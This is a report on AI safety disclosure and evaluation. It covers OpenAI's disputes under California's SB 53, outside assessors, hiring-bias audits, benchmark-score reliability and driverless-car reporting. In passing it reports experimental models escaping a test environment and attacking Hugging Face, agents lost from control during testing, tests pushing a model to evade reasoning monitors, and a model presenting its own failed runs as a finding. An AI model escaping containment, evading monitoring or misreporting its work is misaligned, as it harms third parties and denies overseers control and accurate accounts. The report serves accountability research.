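In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model at that rating, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

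OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on proxies. A framework does little to constrain a model's release if the developer can decide what the framework means in that model's system card.

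The Midas Project's next complaint, in September, depended less on interpretation. In May OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out risk tiers in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the company committed to assigning every new model a tier from one to three in each category. They found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

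OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. On this account, the Astra card lacks the rating that OpenAI had promised for one of the four dangers.

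These remain allegations. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a developer violating its own framework.

Loss of control had become a practical concern by then. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

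California sued OpenAI on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about secure test environments and constant monitoring, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so the case may not settle what that disclosure rule requires. But a company's safety assurances can evidently create legal risk under older laws.

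### Bad news that developers published themselves

OpenAI announced Astra's cybersecurity result before publishing the model's system card. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. A high rating is also evidence that the product is capable, so publishing it may harm a company less than it seems.

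Another result in the Astra card is harder to explain as advertising. Patience reports that OpenAI documented a real decline in how easily people can check the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed this finding came largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning inside unrelated text, but still concluded that safety audits need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

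Anthropic has also published unfavorable comparisons. It rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, a difference customers would have had trouble detecting themselves.

Critics depend on this material. The Midas Project built its February complaint on OpenAI's published risk rating and framework, and MCNAIR could review Anthropic's weapons assessment because Anthropic had published evidence for it. People could notice the missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had publicly promised them. A disclosure rule can therefore be useful even if most people never open the documents, as long as a few specialists do and others listen to those specialists.

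Documentation tends to be less thorough for models that anyone can download, many of which are too small for the frontier laws to cover. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a descriptive card, but only 75 percent had any safety-specific fields, and developers often wrote only general warnings such as "may generate harmful content". Many of these developers have far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic, so the difference in documentation does not measure the laws' effect.

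### Reporting templates

Reuel and colleagues propose a standard format, also called Evaluation Cards, to make test results easier to interpret. Readers can trace a headline score to the benchmark, the part of it the model attempted, and the scoring rule. The card flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that only the developer has reported, and scores that are not comparable because the tests differed. It has separate views for researchers and policy readers.

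The system fills in most fields from existing sources, so developers have little to do and are more likely to adopt it than another form they must complete themselves. But it can't recover settings or tests that a developer never disclosed. It also covers only the first part of a safety argument. A card for a weapons test would need to add the threshold, the uncertainty of the result, the version tested and the reasons for treating the task as a substitute for the real danger.

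### Outside assessors

An outside assessor could check whether a developer left out a test or used an unrepresentative version of a model. Charnock and colleagues write that most outside evaluators have so far tested models through an external connection before release, which tells them little about a developer's internal systems. They recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get about the same access to systems, staff and documents as the developer's own risk assessors.

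The evaluation group METR carried out the first of these assessments at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, a research organization, spent six days at OpenAI. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments.

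Developers worry that on-site evaluators will see trade secrets or expose the companies to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting the evaluators, supervising them and limiting what they can take away. They would let developers redact sensitive information but leave editorial control with the evaluators, so that a company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. They also recommend detailed public reports at least every three months and a published response from the developer.

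State law requires much less. California does not require developers to use outside evaluators, and the yearly audits that Illinois will require check only compliance with its act. Accepted methods are also in short supply. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of an OpenAI policy proposal, warns that comparable transparency reports and third-party audits rely on evaluation methods and a system of certified assessors that don't yet exist.

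When a developer names an outside evaluator without publishing its findings, readers may take the evaluator's participation as approval. A developer could truthfully write that METR had reviewed its monitoring whether METR had found nothing or found several vulnerabilities. One disclosure option that Charnock and colleagues consider, stating only that a review took place, would leave readers unable to tell which was the case. A developer that names an outside evaluator should also publish what the evaluator examined, which of its requests for access the developer refused, and the evaluator's conclusions in its own words.

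## A re-analysis of four million job applications, and repeated audits of the same models

Outsiders need applicants' individual results to find out whether a pooled result hides problems at particular jobs. Vendors rarely share these, but pymetrics did. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) used pymetrics' records to calculate impact ratios separately for each job. All the applications together showed no adverse impact on any racial group, but about one in ten of the jobs with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

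The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short games that measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a role, pymetrics compared the game results of at least 50 current employees with those of randomly chosen people in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5, on average about 58 percent of applicants. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication, but it could not veto their findings.

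### Testing one job at a time

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, and no group's ratio was below 0.8. This agrees with an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers, who also pooled the data. But the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule apply to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each job separately too.

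They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. To test significance, they calculated

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and n₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants of the most selected group, s₂ and n₂ are those of the group in question, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A gap is significant if z is at least 1.96. For example, if a model recommends 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7 and z is 2.15, so the position counts. With 20 of 40 and 14 of 40, the ratio is the same but z is only 1.36, so it does not.

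Running this test on hundreds of positions would produce dozens of significant gaps by luck alone. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the tests' p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups were equal. Each p-value gets its own limit, 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. With 772 tests, the limit is 0.00006 for the smallest p-value and 0.0065 for the hundredth. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to at most 5 percent.

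| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The corrected counts are the better guide to the vendor's models as a whole, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that a regulator investigating one employer might reasonably use the uncorrected test. Sex made much less difference than race. Seventeen positions had adverse impact on women and one on men.

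Summaries of the study have misstated some of these figures. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the 10.6 percent as a share of all jobs in the dataset, but it is a share of the 772 positions with enough data. The 82 positions are 4.7 percent of all 1,746, although some of the untested ones may also have had adverse impact. The researchers' own summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026), says that 26 percent of Black applicants applied to affected positions. In the paper, 26 percent is the share of applications, and 31 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

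### How a total hides the jobs inside it

Stanford HAI explains the effect of pooling using the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The numbers in the table are invented, with 100 applicants from each of two groups for each job.

| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 |
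| Finance | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Both together | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job falls well short of the four-fifths rule, but the total looks perfectly fair.

The real data probably do not fit this pattern exactly, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Averaging can also hide large gaps at some jobs when many others have small ones. In the 82 affected positions, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations if pymetrics had recommended them at the same rate as the most selected group. They sent 39,986 applications to those positions, so the average gap there was 29 percentage points. Averaged over all applications from Black applicants, the same shortfall is 7.5 points. The 29-point figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose these positions for their large gaps.

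Grouping similar jobs also hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 17 percent of the positions tested had adverse impact on them. The only overall ratios below 0.8 were those for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering.

Auditing each job separately makes the samples smaller, so the ratios are more affected by chance. The average position drew 2,404 applications, including roughly 90 from people who said they were Black and 350 from people who said they were white. At that size, a model that recommends 58 percent of both groups in the long run would show a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants only about 2 percent of the time. At a position a tenth of that size, this would happen about 25 percent of the time. A vendor could address this by publishing the pooled ratios along with the number of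 jobs it tested and the number that showed adverse impact.

### What the study cannot establish

About 60 percent of applicants did not disclose their race. Bommasani and colleagues could not count these applicants or test positions where fewer than 30 people disclosed their race, so they think they undercounted the people affected. But, as with the missing data in New York's posted audits, the ratio for any one position could be too high or too low.

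The applicants came from all over the world. Only 16 percent gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The US four-fifths rule may therefore not apply to some of the affected positions.

The study also does not show what caused the gaps. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Bana guesses that behavior in the games stands in for race. Bana adds that the models learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse. Another researcher on the study, Dan Jurafsky, told Stanford University (2026) that "we don't know what is causing these disparities".

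The gaps are surprising because pymetrics tries to remove bias from its models before clients use them. In a study funded by the company, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. As can happen with D-hacking, the models may have satisfied the four-fifths rule only on the data used to build them.

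Adverse impact alone doesn't make a tool illegal. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They also don't know how employers used the recommendations, although they think applicants who weren't recommended were very likely to be rejected.

### What the vendor publishes now

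The data end in December 2022, before New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, so they don't show that any audit posted under the law is wrong. They do contradict the conclusion pymetrics drew from its earlier pooled analysis. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment. The data agreement allowed the company to start fixing any problems before publication and to have its efforts described in the paper, but the paper describes none.

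In the pymetrics audit that Standard Chartered posts, which covers applications from 2024, Black applicants have the highest selection rate of the groups compared, at 59.0 percent, against 57.1 percent for white applicants and 53.9 percent for Asian applicants. In the earlier data, Black applicants had the lowest rate of the four main groups. Harver may have improved its models, or the mix of jobs and applicants may have changed.

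According to the posting, all groups "have nearly equal chances of advancing based on their assessment scores". The lowest race ratio in its table is 0.914. In the 2018 to 2022 data, the lowest pooled ratio among the four main groups was almost the same, at 0.90, yet 82 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants. Similar problems could therefore exist at individual jobs in the 2024 data, and nobody outside the company can tell without job-level figures.

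Harver is not solely to blame. The city's rules include an example in which a vendor gives an auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues read this example as an instruction to merge the data. They recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position. Employers could also ask for job-level results before buying a tool.

An impact ratio compares groups, so even a job-level audit would not show whether a vendor's models keep rejecting the same individuals. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10 percent were recommended for none. Positions turned down 42 percent of applicants on average, so if each had decided independently, about 3 percent would have had that result. The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, in which rejections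 were spread about as they would be if the decisions were independent. They also found 42 pymetrics models that more than one employer used, so some applicants were in effect rejected twice by the same model.

### The same model name a year later

Local Law 144 lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year, counted from the date of the audit rather than the date of the data. Harver's audit is dated July 2025 and covers applications from as early as January 2024. By July 2026, when an employer would need a new audit, the oldest data would be two and a half years old. The tool may have changed in the meantime, especially if it runs on a language model that another company controls.

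*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) studied this problem in start-up funding decisions rather than hiring. Language models from five providers read a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. To audit a model on one pitch, Facchini submitted each of 216 profiles 25 times. The audits ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and took 248,400 requests in all.

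Of the four models audited in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. The table shows five of the nine effects Facchini measured for GPT-4.1. Each figure is the difference in the average amount invested, in standard deviations, and a positive number means the described founders received more.

| Founder characteristic | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
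|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

If nothing had changed, the nine effects together would have differed this much between the first two audits only about 0.5 percent of the time. The evidence for any single change is weaker, and none of the nine changes was significant once Facchini treated the 36 founder names as a sample of possible names and corrected for testing nine effects. For example, the advantage for French names appears to have vanished, but it was measured with only a few names.

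Facchini used the same prompts each time, so the prompts can't explain the difference. But the 2025 records don't identify which model produced the responses, and each model had only one repeat audit, five weeks later, which is too few to show how much results normally vary. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in those five weeks, so either the model changed or a single audit is less precise than it looks.

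When a provider replaces a model, an old audit can direct attention to the wrong measure. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more than the others. In its 2026 successor, that gap fell to about €9,000, but the gap between the two groups' funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement.

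Some findings from an old audit may still hold. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 audits that used the original pitch. Facchini does not call this preference unfair, and neither New York City's law nor the four-fifths rule covers it. Racial bias in hiring seems less stable. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on matched job applications and found that racial bias reversed direction between generations. The earlier bias favored white applicants, but every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favored Black applicants, by up to 3 percentage points.

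### Re-auditing when the model changes

Facchini proposes that a new audit should be triggered by a change to the model rather than by a fixed date. This would require providers to announce changes and to state in every response which version produced it. A company that buys access to a model may not know when the model changes. On October 8, 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed the redirect in a change log, but the model's responses did not show it.

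Facchini reviewed documents from six companies, and none of them guarantees in its contracts that a model will stay the same. The companies promise between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months but gave three for the models in the study. OpenAI also says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's answers even if the model is otherwise the same.

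A full bias audit after every such change would be expensive and often pointless. A cheaper approach would be to run a short standard test after every announced change and order a full audit only if the results shift. Employers could also pay for a fixed version of a model, or run an open model on their own computers, where nobody else can change it.

A new model has not yet screened real applicants, so it has no record to audit. An employer could first test it on stored applications. pymetrics did something similar for Bommasani and colleagues, scoring a sample of past applicants with 495 of its models.

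Auditors would also have to ask their questions the same way each time. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. When the models compared candidates side by side, being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect the researchers measured. If one year's auditor asks a model to rate applicants individually and the next year's asks it to rank them, the published results could differ even though the model has not changed.

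## Independent checks of published benchmark scores

Outsiders can check benchmark scores more easily than bias audits, because they can often put the same questions to the same model. Their checks show that a score can depend on which version of a model the developer entered, how the developer set up the test and what was in the model's training data. No law required companies to publish most of the scores below, so disclosure rules did not cause these faults, but compulsory scores would have them too.

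### Private tests on a public ranking

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by d points should win this share of their contests:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52 percent.

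*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used records of two million contests and found that some developers privately tested several versions of a model and published a score only for the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March. The researchers saw no private tests by academic labs. They could not see the private scores, so they do not know how much Meta gained.

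To measure the possible gain, researchers entered one model twice under different names. The entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, the company that runs the ranking, replied that the confidence intervals of the identical entries overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can enter twice and keep the better score benefits from that noise.

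The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. The study reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the spread of the simulated scores was arbitrary, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure as an estimate of the gain from luck alone. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would gain about 14 points. Scores in the researchers' own experiment were noisier, with margins of about 21 points either way, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would gain about 21 points.

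A 100-point gain would require versions that really differ in how much visitors like them. Arena believes that finding the best version helps everyone. Even so, a reader who compares two companies' scores may be comparing the best of one company's 27 versions with the only version the other company entered.

The effect of luck on this ranking shrinks as visitors keep voting. If luck in the first 3,000 votes produces an 11-point advantage, another 27,000 votes would reduce it to about 1 point, because the first votes would then be only a tenth of the total. Most published results, including those in system cards, come from a fixed set of trials, so the effect of any luck remains.

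Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena planned to label its score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit developers to perhaps three versions at a time. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Arena was defending its own policy and most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking.

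### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden model versions it would take to make a published lead unconvincing.

One check of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed questions from six benchmarks, compared each model with the one ranked just below it. Of 394 such leads, 391 were too small to rule out chance, even before accounting for any selection of results. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors, against a conventional threshold of 1.64 for statistical significance. The ranking is still of some use because models many places apart can differ clearly.

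Whether the few larger leads remain convincing depends on how similar the hidden versions are. Near-identical versions get almost the same questions wrong, so trying more of them adds few chances of a lucky score. In Yang and Chen's main illustration, 27 related versions offer as many chances as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, which raises the threshold from 1.64 standard errors to between about 2.3 and 2.8. One of the three convincing leads would no longer be convincing if the developer had tried just three versions. A lead of 3.01 standard errors on a later edition of the leaderboard remained convincing after every adjustment Yang and Chen reported.

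The same paper shows that averaged scores can mislead readers. For one family of models, Yang and Chen gave two benchmarks equal weight in an average, although one had 14,042 questions and the other had 1,319. The smaller benchmark produced 91 percent of the average's sampling variance. A reader who sees that the developer asked more than 15,000 questions would therefore expect far more precision than the average has.

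### The same benchmark with different settings

An independent run can produce a very different score from the developer's even when both are honest. Reiter (2025) describes such a case involving SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. OpenAI reported a much higher score for its o1 model than Alejandro Cuadron got when he ran the benchmark himself. OpenAI had adapted the test in a way that helped o1. Reiter calls this gaming, but accepts that the change could perhaps be justified. His stronger point is that it made comparison with other systems meaningless.

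A more recent example of such a change involves ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can learn to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9 percent for the model of that name. According to MindStudio, a company that blogs about AI products, OpenAI used an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. Without something similar, a model may have to work out again what it had just learned.

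This is a fair test of Astra if the products people buy also preserve its reasoning. But MindStudio notes that the launch chart compares Astra with older models tested under less favorable conditions, so the gap reflects both a better model and a better setup. Running the older models with the adapter, and Astra without it, would separate the two effects. Readers can seldom make this correction themselves. Reuel and colleagues found that nearly all published results lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them.

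### Questions a model has already seen

Developers train models on text from the internet, where many benchmark questions and answers appear. A model that can solve half of a test's questions without having seen them will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 percent if it has memorized leaked answers to a fifth of the questions.

OpenAI was concerned that Astra's exposure to old software vulnerabilities had affected the model's benchmark results, so it tested Astra again on vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Anthropic's correction to its Opus 4.5 card, about training on a benchmark's public test questions, shows that developers can also lose track of what a model was trained on.

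Training on material similar to a benchmark can double a model's score without making the model much better in general, even if it never sees the exact questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and measured its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests that resemble those on Chatbot Arena. The win rate was 23.5 percent with no Arena data in the mixture and 49.9 percent with 70 percent Arena data, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show how much a developer could gain with human voters.

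The usual remedy is to write new questions and keep most of them private, but outsiders then can't check them for mistakes. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI announced reviews of several benchmarks. It graded one as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### One try, any try or every try

Developers can count success in several ways when they give a model more than one attempt at each question. The table shows how much the results can differ for a model that makes four independent attempts.

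| Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 97% | over 99.9% | 89% |

Being right at least once is enough when a correct answer is easy to recognize, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. It also matters in a weapons test, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. A company that wants to process invoices without supervision needs the figure in the last column.

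*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models answer correctly on a single try with how often they do so consistently. It used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 85.8 percent, with individual scores from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

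The test overrepresents simple tasks that models find hard, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. These figures therefore do not show that leading models fail a seventh of all simple tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a company that uses a model only for text would probably see fewer failures. But the gap between the two ways of counting would exist on any test that a model does not answer perfectly.

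### Whether a benchmark measures what it names

A benchmark called a reasoning test may mostly measure memory or skill at multiple-choice questions. Construct validity, a term from psychology, refers to how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters*, the review by Bean and colleagues, found recurring weaknesses in how benchmark developers defined an ability, chose tasks to represent it and scored the answers.

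The review explains several ways to check validity. The tasks should cover every important part of the ability, so a "coding" test that contains only short exercises is incomplete because it leaves out work in large programs. Scores should also correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and less strongly with scores on tests of unrelated abilities.

Epoch AI checked more directly by giving models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average in October, but the work on every task would still have been rejected or needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures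 as a key finding about the models it was testing.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65 percent on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable. An employer who looked only at the index would have had no reason to prefer Fable.

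The work test has weaknesses too. The October round had only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Epoch had also removed a chart-making task because a model could usually do it acceptably. The test therefore concentrates on what models still get wrong, as Humanity's First Exam does, whereas developers tend to advertise what their models get right.

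### Why the scores are still informative

Defenders of benchmarks can accept all of this and still argue that the scores, taken together, track something real. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a simple way to formalize the argument, the latent factor model. In its basic form,

score of model i on benchmark j = aⱼ + bⱼ × θᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where θᵢ is the model's underlying ability, aⱼ reflects how easy the benchmark is, bⱼ is how strongly its scores depend on the ability, and eᵢⱼ is everything particular to that model on that benchmark. If the last term has a standard deviation of 6 points and is independent across benchmarks, averaging nine benchmarks reduces it to 2 points. One leaked test or lucky run then matters little.

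Averaging scores from several benchmarks does not remove an error that the benchmarks share. ArenaHard's scores correlate 98.6 percent with Chatbot Arena's, but this may be partly because the same style of answer scores well on both. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, training on Arena data raised the ArenaHard score much more than performance elsewhere. Agreement between benchmarks is better evidence when they have different authors, formats and judges.

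Results outside the benchmarks also support the defense and show that progress was real despite the faults described above. Models' scores on mathematics tests rose steeply, and models then helped solve open research problems, whose solutions no test-setter could have leaked. Epoch now partly automates the chart-making task that it dropped from its work test.

Broad indexes are much less useful for choosing between close rivals. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. By late October, Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1's overall score at 166, two points above the earlier published figure and a change as large as Astra's original lead.

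### Details that would expose an artifact

A developer might announce that its new model scored 72 percent on a test where a rival scored 69. To judge that lead, readers first need the number of questions and both models' results on each one. With 300 questions, the new model might have been right on 27 that the rival missed and wrong on 18 that the rival got right. The lead would then be only 1.3 standard errors, and chance could easily explain it. With 3,000 questions and the same proportions, the lead would be 4.2 standard errors.

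The developer should also report how many versions it scored on the test before choosing one, and how similar their results were, because Yang and Chen's method needs both figures. The count should include every model, saved training snapshot and set of instructions tried on the benchmark, since developers could exploit a vague definition of "version".

To judge whether a comparison of two models is fair, readers need to know whether both had the same tools, instructions, number of attempts and computing budget, and how the developer combined the attempts. Time can matter as much as accuracy. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. Without the times, readers might suspect that Astra scored higher because it worked longer.

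Developers should publish the dates when the questions became public and when they stopped adding training data. They should also report the score on newer questions separately. A model that scores 72 percent on old questions and 55 percent on equally hard new ones has probably seen some of the old ones. Developers can publish all of this without revealing private questions, because a numbered list showing which questions each model got right is enough to check one model's lead over another.

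## Case histories: driverless cars, content moderation and clinical software

A law can require developers to report how many versions of a model they tried, but someone still has to define "version". Regulators have faced the same problem with driverless cars, social media and hospital software. Their experience shows how a required measure can fail, but not how often, because three cases are too few and schemes that fail attract more study than those that work.

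### California's count of disengagements

Under rules dating from 2014, companies that tested driverless cars on California's public roads had to report each year how far the cars drove themselves and how often they "disengaged". A disengagement happens when automated driving ends because the technology fails or a safety driver has to take over. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a press release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, gives a total of more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. The companies' reports leave out simulations, private roads, tests in other states and commercial service.

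Companies largely decided for themselves which driver takeovers to count. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a takeover counted only if "safe operation" required the driver to take "immediate manual control". *Mutual Benefit* (2024), which argues for sharing more driverless-car data with the public, notes that the state never clearly defined these terms. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, simulated what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, and left out the cases that would have ended harmlessly. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* calls this probably the right approach, since safety drivers shouldn't hesitate to take over because of a government report. But a company that counted every takeover would look far worse than Waymo, even if it used the same car.

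Apple's reports show how much the definition of a disengagement matters. Until June 2018, the company counted every takeover by a driver and every disengagement by the software. From July, it counted only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. The table combines figures from MacRumors (*Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All*, 2019), Bigelow (*Self-Driving Test Miles Zoom In California*, 2019) and Fortune (2021).

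| Period | Miles | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018, all counted | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.3 |
| July to November 2018, "important" only | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |
| Both periods together | 80,739 | 76,585 | 1.1 |
| 2019 | 7,544 | 64 | 118 |
| 2020 | 18,805 | 130 | 145 |

Apple's reported miles per disengagement rose about 6,000-fold when it changed its definition of a disengagement. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Apple had gone from one mile per disengagement to 118 the next year. Compared with the second half of 2018 alone, the figure had fallen from 2,005 miles to 118. Neither comparison reveals much about the cars, because Apple had changed what it counted and may have changed it again. Fortune then took the rise from 118 to 145 miles as a sign of better technology, but there were so few disengagements that chance could explain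 the difference.

### Easy roads and hard roads

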